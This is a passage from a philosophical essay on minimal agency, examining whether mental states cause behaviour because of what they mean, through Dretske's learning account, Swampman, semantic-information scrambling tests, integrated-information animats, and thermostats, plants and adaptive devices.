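Lockery and Stich's main evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons carry signals from the siphon, and Lockery and Stich treat each as an indicator of touch on one region of it. A shock to the tail makes the animal withdraw its gill much more strongly. When experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a tail shock, the gill's response to that neuron increased, while its response to an unpaired neuron did not. Later work located the change at the junction between the sensory neuron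 and the motor neuron. This is much what we would expect from Dretske's theory, since the strengthened connection came from the indicator of whatever predicted the shock.

These experiments differ from Dretske's examples in two ways. First, Dretske had in mind operant conditioning, in which an animal's own action brings the reward, whereas these experiments used classical conditioning, in which one stimulus predicts another whatever the animal does. Second, the slug's learning strengthened an existing connection instead of creating a new one. Lockery and Stich argue that neither difference matters, because in every case what an indicator is correlated with explains why its connection was strengthened rather than another's.

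A sceptic might still object that the junction responds to the timing of the neuron's activity, not to what that activity means. The junction grows stronger when the sensory neuron is active at around the time of the shock, so an electrode that made the neuron fire at the right moments should have the same effect, even if nothing touched the siphon. Dretske can accept this. Outside the laboratory, the neuron fires at the right moments because something is touching that part of the siphon, so the fact that it indicates touch is a real, though indirect, part of the explanation.

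Lockery and Stich doubt that the theory gives these states definite enough meanings. They use Dretske's example of a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul. The bird now also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. The state that makes it turn away is correlated with foul-tasting monarchs, with monarchs in general, and with monarchs and viceroys together. Dretske says that a state represents the feature that explains why the state gained control of the behaviour. Lockery and Stich reason that the bird's state must therefore represent foul-tasting monarchs, because their taste taught the bird to turn away.

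The same rule has an odd result for a rat whose lever delivers food during only some flashes of a light. The rat can't tell these flashes from the others and presses the lever at all of them, but its internal state would represent only the flashes with food. The state would therefore be wrong at every flash without food. If a state instead represented whatever triggers it, it could never be wrong, and the possibility of error is one of the things that distinguish beliefs from mere reactions.

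Human beliefs are also much more specific. A man can believe there is beer in the fridge without believing there is ale, and he can believe the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell a diamond from a fake. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's theory is a poor model of human belief but a promising one for animal behaviour. Even with a complete description of two rats' nervous systems, we would need to know their histories to explain how one came to press the lever when the light goes on while its identical twin did not.

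This problem is smaller for the minimal definition than for a theory of human belief, because the definition doesn't require beliefs as precise as ours. But it does assume that the state means something. If nothing settled whether the bird's state was about monarchs or about a wider class of butterflies, "because of what it means" would be vague in the same way.

### Does the past explain today's peck?

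Suppose someone replaces all the red pellets with red plastic beads overnight. In the morning the bird pecks at the beads as eagerly as ever. Its visual state occurs without a pellet but has the same effect, because the effect depends on how the bird's nervous system is connected now. The old correlation between the state and pellets explains how the connection arose, but it is hard to see how it explains this peck.

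Dretske conceded much of this in a 1990 paper that Lalor discusses. He accepted that an event's meaning does not explain why the event has its effect on a given occasion, since a similar event without the meaning would have had the same effect. The meaning instead helps explain why events of that type have that type of effect.

Whether this is enough depends on what we want to explain. The present state of the bird's nerves and muscles explains the movement of its beak. But the bird's behaviour, in Dretske's sense, is the visual state's causing the peck, and to explain that we also need to know why a state of that type causes pecking. The structuring cause explains this for today's peck as much as for yesterday's. Similarly, a car started this morning because someone turned the key, and also because someone at the factory wired the ignition to the starter motor. The wiring was done years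 ago, but it would be strange to say that it explains only why the car starts in general and not why it started today.

Other philosophers have tried to give meaning a more immediate role. Colin Allen returns to the banknote example. A single forgery buys as much as a genuine bill, but only because most bills are genuine. If forgeries were everywhere, shopkeepers would stop accepting any bills. Similarly, a brain state that lacked its usual meaning might still have its usual effect, but only because most states of that type do have that meaning. This fits the bird fairly well, since one morning of plastic beads wouldn't change its behavior, but after enough of them it would presumably stop pecking.

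Lalor thinks Dretske, Dennett and Allen concede too much by assuming that the power of a mental state must lie wholly inside the head. He imagines a man who wants charcoal briquets for his grill but doesn't know exactly what they are. The man looks up a dealer in the phone book and buys what the dealer certifies as briquets. If that dealer were closed, he would find another, and his body would move quite differently, but he would still end up with briquets. We can state this regularity only by mentioning briquets. Lalor infers that the man's desire has its power partly through the phone book and the dealer.

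The example shows that a list of muscle movements would miss the pattern in what the man does. It less clearly answers someone who fears that what a state means has no effect. That person can agree that the pattern involves briquets and still insist that, at each moment, the man's muscles respond only to his nerves. If Dretske is right, the reply is that we were asking about what the man does, not about his muscles.

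### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy, known as Swampman, walks and talks just like the original, but he has learned nothing and has no ancestors. So if meaning depends on history, his states have no meaning.

A Swampbird would raise the same problem for Dretske's conditions. It is a perfect copy of the trained bird and pecks at the first red pellet it sees. By Dretske's standard, its peck isn't an action because it never learned to peck at red pellets, while the original bird's peck is an action. Yet both birds make exactly the same movement for the same immediate reasons. A distinction that makes no difference to what the birds do may well not separate agents from non-agents.

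Several defenders of history-based theories accept the result. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau regard their theories as empirical, which means that our intuitions about a chance duplicate have little authority over them. We are used to a world in which anything that looks and behaves like a member of a kind belongs to that kind, and Swampman is by design an exception. An argument from biological function also supports the result. If a man has a heart attack at the moment when a copy of him appears, something is wrong with his heart, because natural selection favoured hearts that pump blood. The organ in the copy's chest fails in the same way, but nothing is wrong with it, because it has no history that gave it a function. By the same reasoning, no state of Swampman's brain can represent the world incorrectly, so none of them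 represents anything, because a state must be able to be incorrect in order to represent.

Lalor accepts that meaning requires a suitable causal history but argues that the history can be very short. His Swampman raises a hand to shoo a fly. If there is a fly, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving, and if there isn't, he stops. Once his states begin to guide his actions, the results help keep the underlying connections in place. The connections then persist partly because of flies, and his states come to be about flies. Millikan and Karen Neander deny that a creature without an evolutionary past can really learn, and Neander calls what it does "replica-learning". Lalor considers this dogmatic because he thinks any causal process that ties the creature's states to the right things should be enough.

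If he is right, Swampbird becomes an agent within a few rewarded pecks, which is much easier to believe than that it never does. But the first peck, before any feedback, remains a problem, because the state that causes it has no meaning and yet the peck looks just like the original bird's. I think a defender of Dretske should admit this but deny that meaning therefore explains nothing. The original bird's visual state causes pecking because it was correlated with red pellets when the bird was learning, whereas Swampbird's causes pecking because of a stroke of lightning. Meaning is therefore part of the explanation of the original bird's behaviour but not of Swampbird's, even though the two birds behave alike.

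### Potter and Mitchell on patterns and meaning

Potter and Mitchell put more weight on how nervous systems work in the present. In their 2022 paper, they start from the fact that a neuron's firing doesn't depend on most of the detail in the signals it receives. Suppose a neuron has five inputs and fires whenever at least three are active within a few milliseconds. Of the 32 possible combinations of active and silent inputs, 16 make it fire. If the first three inputs are active, replacing them with the last three changes the physical details, but the neuron still fires. It stops firing only if the change leaves fewer than three inputs active.

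Philosophers call the broader pattern multiply realisable because many different physical states can realise it. Potter and Mitchell argue that the cause is then the pattern rather than the particular state that realises it. When we say that $A$ caused $X$, we usually imply that $X$ would not have happened without $A$. The neuron would not have fired without the pattern "at least three active", but it might still have fired without the exact combination that occurred, because another of the sixteen could have taken its place.

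The argument relies on a view of causes as things that make a difference, whereas many people, including many neuroscientists, think of a cause more as something that pushes. In response, *Beyond Mechanism* (Potter and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a ball that breaks a window. The ball supplies the energy, but the window breaks only because the glass is no stronger than it is. We rarely mention the strength of the glass because it is fixed and familiar. The corresponding properties of a neuron, which the neuroscientist Peter Tse calls its criteria for firing, are unfamiliar. They also differ from one neuron to the next and change with learning and even from moment to moment. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* mentions that researchers can make a rodent freeze by using light to switch on selected neurons in its central amygdala. An explanation that left out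 the criteria for firing would not tell us why switching on those neurons makes the animal freeze.

This is a good argument that patterns matter, but it doesn't show that meanings do. The soprano's glass would pass the same test, even though the meaning of what she sings has no effect on it. Countless different arrangements of moving air molecules would have made up the same note, and any of them would have broken the glass, so the broader pattern makes the difference here too.

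Potter and Mitchell add that the pattern of brain activity that comes to stand for something is often arbitrary. It may involve whichever cells happened to be active during some experience, and a different group could have done the same job. The physics of the glass explains why one note breaks it and another doesn't, but nothing in the physics of an arbitrary pattern explains why it should make an animal flee. To explain that, we have to say what the pattern coincided with in the past, and how learning or natural selection shaped other neurons to respond to it.

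A pattern can have meaning for an animal in more than one way. Lampreys move away from a large looming shadow and towards a small moving object. The 2025 paper calls the meaning of such signals pragmatic, because it consists in a ready-made response that has helped lampreys survive. In more complex animals, some states only register that something is there, and other parts of the brain use that information. Potter and Mitchell call the meaning of these states semantic, and it depends on a whole network of connections built up through experience. They hold that in both cases a pattern's effects depend on its meaning.

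This part of the argument uses Dretske's structuring causes, so the Swampman objection applies to it too. Swampman's neurons would respond to the same patterns without any of the history. Potter and Mitchell's claim that neural patterns have causal power solely because of what they mean is therefore too strong, unless they accept that the same patterns have causal power in Swampman for some other reason. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) says more cautiously that behaviour is "primarily" the product of what is meaningful to the system.

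### Is the agent itself a cause?

Potter and Mitchell also argue for agent causation, the view that the organism as a whole causes what it does. The usual alternative is that events inside the organism, such as the onset of a desire, cause what it does. Critics of that alternative object that the agent disappears, becoming only the place where one event leads to another. Potter and Mitchell argue that beliefs and desires can't act alone, because only an agent can have them, and neurons don't want anything. Natural selection also acted on whole organisms, so food is good for the bacterium and not for its receptors. When an animal decides what to do, many regions of its brain influence one another until they settle on a course of action, and Potter and Mitchell say that this process is the agent deciding.

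All of this may be true without the agent being a cause in addition to its states. Someone who thinks a desire caused the act can agree that the desire belonged to the whole organism and would have meant nothing outside it. The minimal definition doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a system can satisfy it whether we attribute the effect to its states or to the system itself.

The definition also doesn't need Potter and Mitchell's requirement that the physical world not be fully deterministic. They include it to answer the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who asked what a higher-level pattern could cause if the underlying physics already causes everything. Potter and Mitchell argue that if the smallest details don't settle what happens next, there is some "causal slack" that lets the system's organisation affect the outcome. But the neuron with five inputs would be just as sensitive to the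 number of active inputs in a deterministic world, and a bird there could learn about red pellets in the same way. Indeterminism may matter for free will, but what a state means can change what a system does without it.

### What the minimal definition needs

On Dretske's account, a system meets the minimal definition of agency if it contains reliable indicators and learns to act on them because of what they indicate. The sea slug is good evidence that such systems exist. But the account also depends on two claims that biology can't establish: that explaining why a state has a certain effect is part of explaining what the system does, and that a correlation with the right kind of history amounts to meaning.

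Potter and Mitchell's account requires systems whose parts respond to broad patterns rather than details, as nervous systems plainly do. It also depends on counting whatever makes a difference as a cause, and on a history that explains why those patterns have the effects they do. That history can involve natural selection as well as learning, so their account would allow the definition to cover creatures that never learn.

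If only the immediate push from one physical state to the next counts as a cause, then both accounts fail, and no one has ever done anything because of what a thought meant. That conclusion is a serious drawback of such a narrow idea of causation. But avoiding it has a drawback too, because the meanings in the definition then depend on the past. Even if we examined every cell of the trained bird and of Swampbird, we couldn't tell which one was the agent.

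## Does the meaning belong to the system or to whoever describes it?

Suppose a shop puts the wrong price on a jar of honey. The label is mistaken only because people use labels to state prices, so its meaning is derived from them. If a shopper believes the label, she is mistaken too, but her belief seems to have original meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone else interpreting it. The minimal definition requires original meaning, or at least meaning that exists for the system itself. Otherwise a system could become an agent just because somebody found a use for its states.

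### Is any meaning original?

The philosopher John Searle used this distinction against the claim that computers think. He argued that a computer handles symbols by their form alone, and that the symbols are about bank balances or chess positions only for the people who use it. A more sophisticated program would not change this. Human thoughts, by contrast, have their meaning without anyone interpreting them.

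Daniel Dennett replied that no meaning is original, not even ours. One of his examples is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a state that we can take to mean "quarter". If a metal slug of the same size and weight has the same effect, that is an error. American mints once struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the quarter, so drinks machines respond to both coins in the same way. If the machine moves to Panama, to an owner who picked it because it accepts quarter-balboas, the same state now means "quarter-balboa" and the American quarter counts as the slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

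Searle could accept all of this, since he thinks that machines have only derived meaning. Dennett's next example is harder for him. A woman who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to protect her. It has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, and over four centuries it will need plans that she never thought of. On Searle's view, its states still have only derived meaning, because it exists to serve her. But in Richard Dawkins's picture, natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes. If the robot's meanings are derived because of how it came to exist, then so are ours, even though genes have no thoughts for our meanings to derive from.

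Dennett locates meaning in patterns that we find by taking the intentional stance. We treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires and would act sensibly on them, then check whether it does what we predict. The stance works very well for people and fairly well for chess programs. When two interpretations work equally well, Dennett thinks no hidden fact makes one of them correct. For example, a frog snaps at small dark things that move, and will swallow a lead pellet if somebody throws one. This is a mistake if the frog's visual state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark thing".

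The argument about genes confuses where a meaning came from with whose it is. A woman gets her height from her parents, but it is still her height. Dretske accepted that a robot like the sleeper's could acquire original meaning by learning from its surroundings, though not when its builder first switched it on. But that reply doesn't make meanings definite. The bird that learned to avoid monarch butterflies showed that learned states can be as ambiguous as the frog's.

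If Dennett is right, a thermostat and a trained bird differ only in how much the intentional stance helps us to predict them, and there would often be no answer to which meaning made the difference. The minimal definition would be weakened most in its phrase "because of what they mean". If calling a state "food ahead" only helps us to predict the animal, then the meaning summarises what the animal does and can hardly be why the animal does it. Agency would still be more than a matter of opinion, since anyone who ignored the patterns would make worse predictions. But we could use the definition only to tell when it is useful to explain a system by meanings, not when meanings make a difference to the system.

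### The scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test of meaning that doesn't rely on users or interpreters. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is "causally necessary for the system to maintain its ...". The test is to break the correlation between the system and its environment, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system survives less well.

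In an invented example, an animal must find food that is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and it starves if it goes the wrong way. One bit inside the animal always matches the side the food is on, and the animal goes to the side this bit indicates. Another bit always matches the colour of a wall, which is equally likely to be black or white. To scramble a bit, we imagine many such animals and shuffle the bit's values among them at random. Each value stays as common as before, but it is no longer related to the animal's surroundings.

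| What we scramble | Information left (bits) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| The wall-colour bit | 1 | 1 |
| The food bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both bits | 0 | 0.5 |

Scrambling the food bit halves the animal's chance of survival, while scrambling the wall-colour bit doesn't affect it. The animal therefore has one bit of semantic information. The wall-colour bit is just as accurate and might be useful to a scientist, but it has no meaning for the animal.

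For the general definition, let $X_0$ and $Y_0$ be the states of the system and its environment at the start, and $X_\tau$ the system's state at a later time $\tau$. A viability function $V$ measures how far the system still exists at that time. Full scrambling replaces the joint probabilities $p(x_0, y_0)$ with the products $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, which removes every correlation. The value of the information is the loss of viability that results:

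$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat{p}_{X_\tau})$$

The hat marks the scrambled case. In the example, the value is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. To find out which part of the information is responsible, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble partially. They use a function $\phi$ that puts some states of the environment into one group, so that the system's state can still depend on the group but not on which member of it occurred. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that can remain without any change in viability:

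$$\mathcal{S} = \min_{\phi}\, I_{\hat{p}^{\phi}}(X_0; Y_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\hat{p}^{\phi}_{X_\tau}) = V(p_{X_\tau})$$

In their own simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle with exact information about where, which amounts to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to distinguish food at the far left, food in any of the three middle places and food at the far right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so distinguishing them takes about 1.37 bits, and the remaining 0.95 bits are meaningless. The meaning of a state of the agent is the probability of food in each place, given that state, after the meaningless information is removed.

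The test gives sensible results for some familiar things. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would not crumble noticeably faster over the next year, so rocks have almost no semantic information. Hurricanes don't have much either, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would hold together about as well over the next hour. But a bird that has hidden food, and remembers where, would be much more likely to die if we moved it to a different forest.

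The bird's memory is stored information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also cover information that a system acquires over time, like a bacterium's information about where the sugar is. To measure it, they scramble the flow of information from the environment to the system at every step. This flow is the same conditional mutual information, $I(S';E \mid S)$, that measured the environment's influence in the one-bit examples. Under a rule that an agent must outweigh its environment, this influence would count against the system, but here it gives the system's states their meaning.

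Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. On this view, agency comes in degrees and does not depend on a system's history. Swampbird, the chance copy of the trained bird, would be an agent from its first peck, because cutting the link between its visual state and the pellets would starve it, just as it would starve the original.

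### Who decides what counts as survival?

Someone must still choose the system's boundary, the time scale and the range of starting conditions for the test, so its results are relative to a frame, much like measures of self-influence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest finding agents automatically by searching for the choices that give the most semantic information, but they leave this to future work.

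Someone must also choose the viability function. The authors' own choice is negative entropy:

$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_{x_\tau} p(x_\tau)\log p(x_\tau)$$

Living things occupy a tiny fraction of their possible states. By one estimate, only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ of the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms is a living bacterium, so a bacterium with high entropy is almost certainly dead. Low entropy doesn't guarantee life, though, since an animal frozen in ice may have less entropy than a live one.

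Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, and that this looks like the approach they reject, in which an outsider assigns the system a goal. They answer that a viability function applies to any physical system, and that almost any goal requires the system to keep existing. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, go further and call viability "endogenously defined", meaning defined from within the system. Both descriptions are partly right. A scientist chooses to measure lifetime, but how long an animal lives and whether scrambling shortens its life don't depend on that choice.

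Sowinski and colleagues simulated a forager that moves at a constant speed, burns fuel and dies when the fuel runs out. It turns towards food that comes within a distance $R$ and collects food within a shorter distance $r$. They added random errors to the direction it turned, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error. Small errors made almost no difference to the forager's expected lifetime, but it fell sharply once the errors passed a threshold.

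The threshold follows from the geometry. A forager that sets off at the wrong angle still passes close enough to collect the food if its error is no larger than the angle whose sine is $r/R$. If it can sense food twice as far away as it can collect it, it can be wrong by 30 degrees either way, so it needs to know only which sixth of the circle to aim for. That takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. The threshold did not move when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or search strategy. It also did not move when they used median lifetime instead of the mean, so the scientist's choice of lifetime measure matters little in this model.

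The result does depend on a smaller choice, which is whether to ignore slight losses of viability. Even errors below the threshold make the forager travel a little further. Read strictly, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so the accuracy that would save those few steps counts as meaningful. Sowinski and colleagues treat such losses as negligible, which is reasonable, but they make that judgement from outside the system.

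Other applications differ in how much the scientist decides. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) stays close to the original idea and applies it to bacteria that swim along chemical gradients. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to include information that a system needs to "achieve its goal", and measures viability by how much information a communication channel can carry. Engineers chose that goal, so the resulting meaning is derived in the way that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. These are theoretical models, though the review *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a proposed experiment in a flow reactor, a vessel through which chemicals pass continuously.

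The test also doesn't remove all of Dennett's ambiguity. Suppose an animal has information about two food sources and has time to reach only one, but either would keep it alive. We could scramble either piece of information without harm, but not both. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that the minimum in their definition then has more than one solution, and each gives the animal's state a different meaning.

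### Two simulated brains

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, looks for meaning in a system's causal structure rather than in its survival. Her animats are simple simulated creatures with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, each either on or off. Blocks fall towards an animat one at a time, drifting left or right, and it must catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its sensors respond to any block above them, whatever the block's height, so the animat has to combine information from different moments.

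Fifty populations of animats, whose networks began with no connections between their elements, evolved for 60,000 generations, with the most successful animats leaving the most offspring. Thirteen populations produced animats that made no mistakes, and in six of these the networks had feedback connections. Albantakis compares an animat from one of those six with a perfect animat whose network is purely feedforward, meaning signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. A feedforward network can still respond to the recent past, because a signal takes several steps to pass through it.

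One way to look for meaning is to measure how much information an animat's internal states carry about the blocks, beyond what its sensors currently show. Earlier work on a similar task, with larger animats, found only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis objects to this method mainly because an investigator must first decide which features of the blocks to look for. The correlation then means something to the investigator but may play no part in what the animat does. Similarly, when neuroscientists train a program to identify what someone is looking at from their brain activity, the program may use information that the brain itself never uses.

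She turns instead to integrated information ($\Phi$), roughly the least that a system would lose by being cut in two. Like effective information, it depends on every possible state of the elements. $\Phi$ is above zero only if every part of the system both affects the rest and is affected by it. The feedforward animat has a $\Phi$ of zero because it always has some part that the others don't affect. In the recurrent animat, two hidden elements feed back to each other and together have a $\Phi$ above zero. The sensors and motors aren't part of this unit, because nothing inside the animat affects its sensors and its motors affect nothing inside it.

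Albantakis infers that only the recurrent animat contains something for which information could be meaningful. The feedforward animat is a cascade of switches, and an observer would have to draw any boundary around it. A boundary that doesn't depend on an observer requires much more than self-influence. In a row of memory registers like Hartle's, the present state partly fixes the next, but $\Phi$ is still zero. She thinks the recurrent animat's two elements could at most specify something like "this way, not that way" or "same or different", and she doesn't claim that the animat understands blocks or has goals.

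Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test would not separate the two animats in this way. If we count success at the task as viability, scrambling the information from the sensors would lower both animats' perfect scores. Albantakis could answer that the score was the experimenter's goal, not the animats'. But her own measure, unlike the scrambling test, doesn't identify what a state is about. Two elements that fed back to each other in a sealed box could have a $\Phi$ above zero even if their states indicated nothing outside the box.

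### A system's own summary

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, offer another way to separate the system's point of view from the observer's: they distinguish the summary a complex system itself uses from the summary an observer makes of it. Any useful summary leaves out most of the detail. A bacterium, for example, contains a huge number of molecules, but the level of one signalling protein controls the rotation of its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it. The bacterium therefore uses a summary that leaves out most of its chemistry, whether or not anyone describes it. An observer might instead summarise the bacterium as a device for climbing sugar gradients.

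The two summaries can lead to different predictions when conditions change. When the temperature rises, *E. coli* turns down the genes it uses to breathe oxygen, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a shortage of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between temperature and these genes. An observer who modelled the bacteria as following a fixed rule about temperature would not have predicted this.

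Horibe and Suzuki hold that a system is an agent only if it produces its own summary, the summary controls the system's parts, and this arrangement arises from the system's own activity. They deny agency to the governor of a steam engine because the angle of its arms controls the steam valve directly, without summarising anything. They also deny it to learning programs that have internal summaries because designers set the programs' objectives, an argument that also bears on language models.

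The idea of an internal summary is helpful because it identifies distinctions that a system makes whether or not anyone is watching. The food-seeking agent makes such a distinction when it treats three places as one. The case against designed systems is weaker. Horibe and Suzuki accept that an observer's model can match a system perfectly, and mention that the bacterium's method of following gradients is mathematically equivalent to an optimal one. They reply that how the system came to work as it does is what matters. But this reply brings back Dennett's question about the sleeper's robot and makes agency depend on the past again.

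They also concede that the measures they recommend are still evaluations from outside. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a property measured from outside can still belong to the system, just as a fever belongs to the patient even when a nurse reads the thermometer.

### The costs of survival and structure

If meaning depends on survival, a system whose survival is never at stake has no meanings. AlphaZero's representation of its opponent's queen can decide a game, but the program survives whether it wins or loses. The same rule would make many human thoughts meaningless, such as a memory of a poem that has never helped anyone stay alive. The rule also fails for self-sacrifice. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend the hive usually dies, so her information about the bear has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative value as a sign of misrepresentation, but the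 bee was right about the bear. We could avoid this problem by treating the hive as the system, but then the information would be meaningful for the hive and not for the bee.

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, removes the link to survival. He keeps the scrambling but measures any change in what happens later, per bit scrambled. His example is the Buddha, whose teachings changed the world without much effect on whether he or his descendants survived. This measure would let in AlphaZero, but also almost everything else, even the scratches on the stone, because rain wears the stone differently depending on where they are. The second condition of the minimal definition would then add very little to the first.

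If meaning depends on causal structure, however, behaviour can't show whether a system has meaning. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time. On a harder task, in which animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, evolution favoured more integrated networks because they do more with fewer elements. A larger feedforward network could have done the same job.

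This fits badly with a definition that requires meaning to affect what a system does. One could reply, as with Swampbird, that the same behaviour can have different explanations in different systems. But Dretske had a reason to say that the original bird pecks because of what its state means, since the pellets had helped connect that state to pecking. A feedback loop between two elements doesn't, by itself, bring anything outside the animat into the explanation.

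## Do thermostats, plants and bacteria count, and must an agent be alive?

The minimal definition of agency seems to include thermostats. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when the room warms to 21. At 20 degrees the heater stays on if it was on and stays off if it was off, so the thermostat's present state helps determine its next one. That state also indicates something about the room's past temperature, because a heater running at 20 degrees means that the room was at 19 more recently than at 21. An engineer built the thermostat this way because its states track the temperature.

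We could exclude the thermostat by saying that its meanings are the engineer's and not its own, but Dennett argues that natural selection gave us our meanings in much the same way as the engineer gave the thermostat its meanings. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a different reason in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under what he calls the unity condition, we should explain behaviour by a goal only if no single mechanism accounts for the same range of behaviour. Everything a thermostat does to keep the room near 20 degrees goes through one strip and one circuit, so we lose nothing by describing the circuit instead. A dog that wants to get into the kitchen may push the door, scratch at it, whine, or run round through the garden, and it is hard to say what these have in common without mentioning the kitchen.

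The condition is sensible, but a heating system would meet it if the system could also close the windows, lower the blinds and phone the owner, using a separate mechanism for each job. The system's goal would then be a convenient summary of what it does. It isn't obvious that the extra equipment would make it an agent.

### Must an agent learn?

Dretske excludes the thermostat because, unlike the bird with the red pellets, it has never learned anything. Butlin reports that Dennett objected in 1991, asking why learning must connect an internal state to behaviour when evolution or a designer could make the same connection. One reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it does assume that thermostats and plants are not agents, which is the question here.

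Dretske's example of a plant is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower whose blossoms change from red to a paler colour at the height of summer. The red flowers suit hummingbirds, and the paler ones suit the hawkmoths that remain after the hummingbirds leave. Some state inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change. The plant presumably has this arrangement because its ancestors made more seeds when their flowers changed at the right time. If so, the state controls the colour partly because of what it indicates, just as the bird's visual state controls its pecking, although the plant inherited the connection instead of learning it.

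In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske argues that the difference between natural selection and learning is important. Suppose a choir admits only people who can sing in tune. The auditions explain why everyone in the choir can sing in tune, but not why Maria can. Her lessons or her ear for music would explain that. Dretske thinks natural selection is like the auditions. It explains why the surviving plants are ones that change colour, but not why this particular plant does. Learning changes the individual, so it can explain what the individual does.

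The comparison with auditions leaves out inheritance. Surviving plants pass on their genes, whereas choir members don't pass on their voices. A complicated mechanism needs many genetic changes, and these would be very unlikely to come together in one plant if selection had not already made the earlier ones common. Karen Neander has argued along these lines that selection does help explain the traits of individuals.

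Dennett also sees learning and evolution as versions of one process. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes his "Tower of Generate and Test", which begins with Darwinian creatures that adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, one level up, also adapt by trial and error within their lifetimes. Popperian creatures can try out options internally and discard the bad ones without acting on them, and Gregorian creatures use social tools such as language. If the bird's trial and error repeats on a small scale what happened to the gilia's ancestors, it is hard to see why only the bird's learning should give a state the right kind of meaning.

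*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* offers another reason to doubt the learning requirement. It argues that information can help to explain even fixed responses, and that we can detect this by changing what a sensory state indicates without changing its causal role. We could do this to a gilia by growing it in spring under lamps that imitate midsummer. The internal state would still change the colour of the flowers, but it would no longer indicate the season, and the pale flowers would open while the hummingbirds were still around. This is close to the scrambling test for semantic information. It shows that the indication affects whether the response succeeds, but we still need the history to show that it affects whether the response occurs.

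Some plants may satisfy the learning requirement. The philosopher Fred Adams holds that plants and bacteria have hardwired responses to the here and now. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo disagree in *Are Plants Cognitive*, which reviews evidence of anticipation, learning and memory in plants. A familiar candidate is the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when disturbed but stops doing so if the disturbance keeps happening and does no harm. This is learning of a sort, but the plant has only dropped an old response. Dretske requires learning to connect an internal state to a new movement, as food connected the bird's visual state to pecking.

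The learning requirement also excludes much animal behaviour. A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the sea by heading for the brighter horizon, which it has had no chance to learn to do. If the crawl isn't an action, the turtle becomes an agent only later, when experience has shaped some of its behaviour. Butlin suggests that one might defend the requirement by saying that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into making it. That is a good description of what learning adds, but it seems better suited to a more advanced kind of agency than to minimal agency.

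### Rules that change with use

Kagan and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. The rule by which a system turns input into output must itself change as a result of the system's own activity. They distinguish three classes of system, writing $I$ for the input, $R$ for the response and $\varepsilon$ for random noise. In Class I, the response is just the input multiplied by some factor:

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\, I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

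The factor $\alpha$ may drift over time, but it never depends on the input. Anyone who knew the factor could work back from the response to the input, apart from the noise. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation $\mathcal{T}$, which may filter or reshape the input so that nobody could recover it from the response:

$$R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$$

Class II systems can also have memory. The main example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. In a Class III system, the transformation changes after each response, according to a rule $\mathcal{G}$:

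$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

An amplifier that turned itself down after every loud output would belong to Class III. Kagan and colleagues simulated a more elaborate device, a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity based on its recent activity, as many sensory receptors do. When they fed it a signal of steadily rising frequency, its sensitivity rose. An ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, and their model thermostat's sensitivity never changed.

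Kagan and colleagues state that belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. The device shows why, because a component can adjust its sensitivity without doing anything on its own account. Yet they also call this kind of adaptation a "minimal expression of agency" and refer elsewhere to "Class III agency". Meeting a condition that is only necessary does not justify either phrase. The work is so far a preprint, released in January 2026 without peer review.

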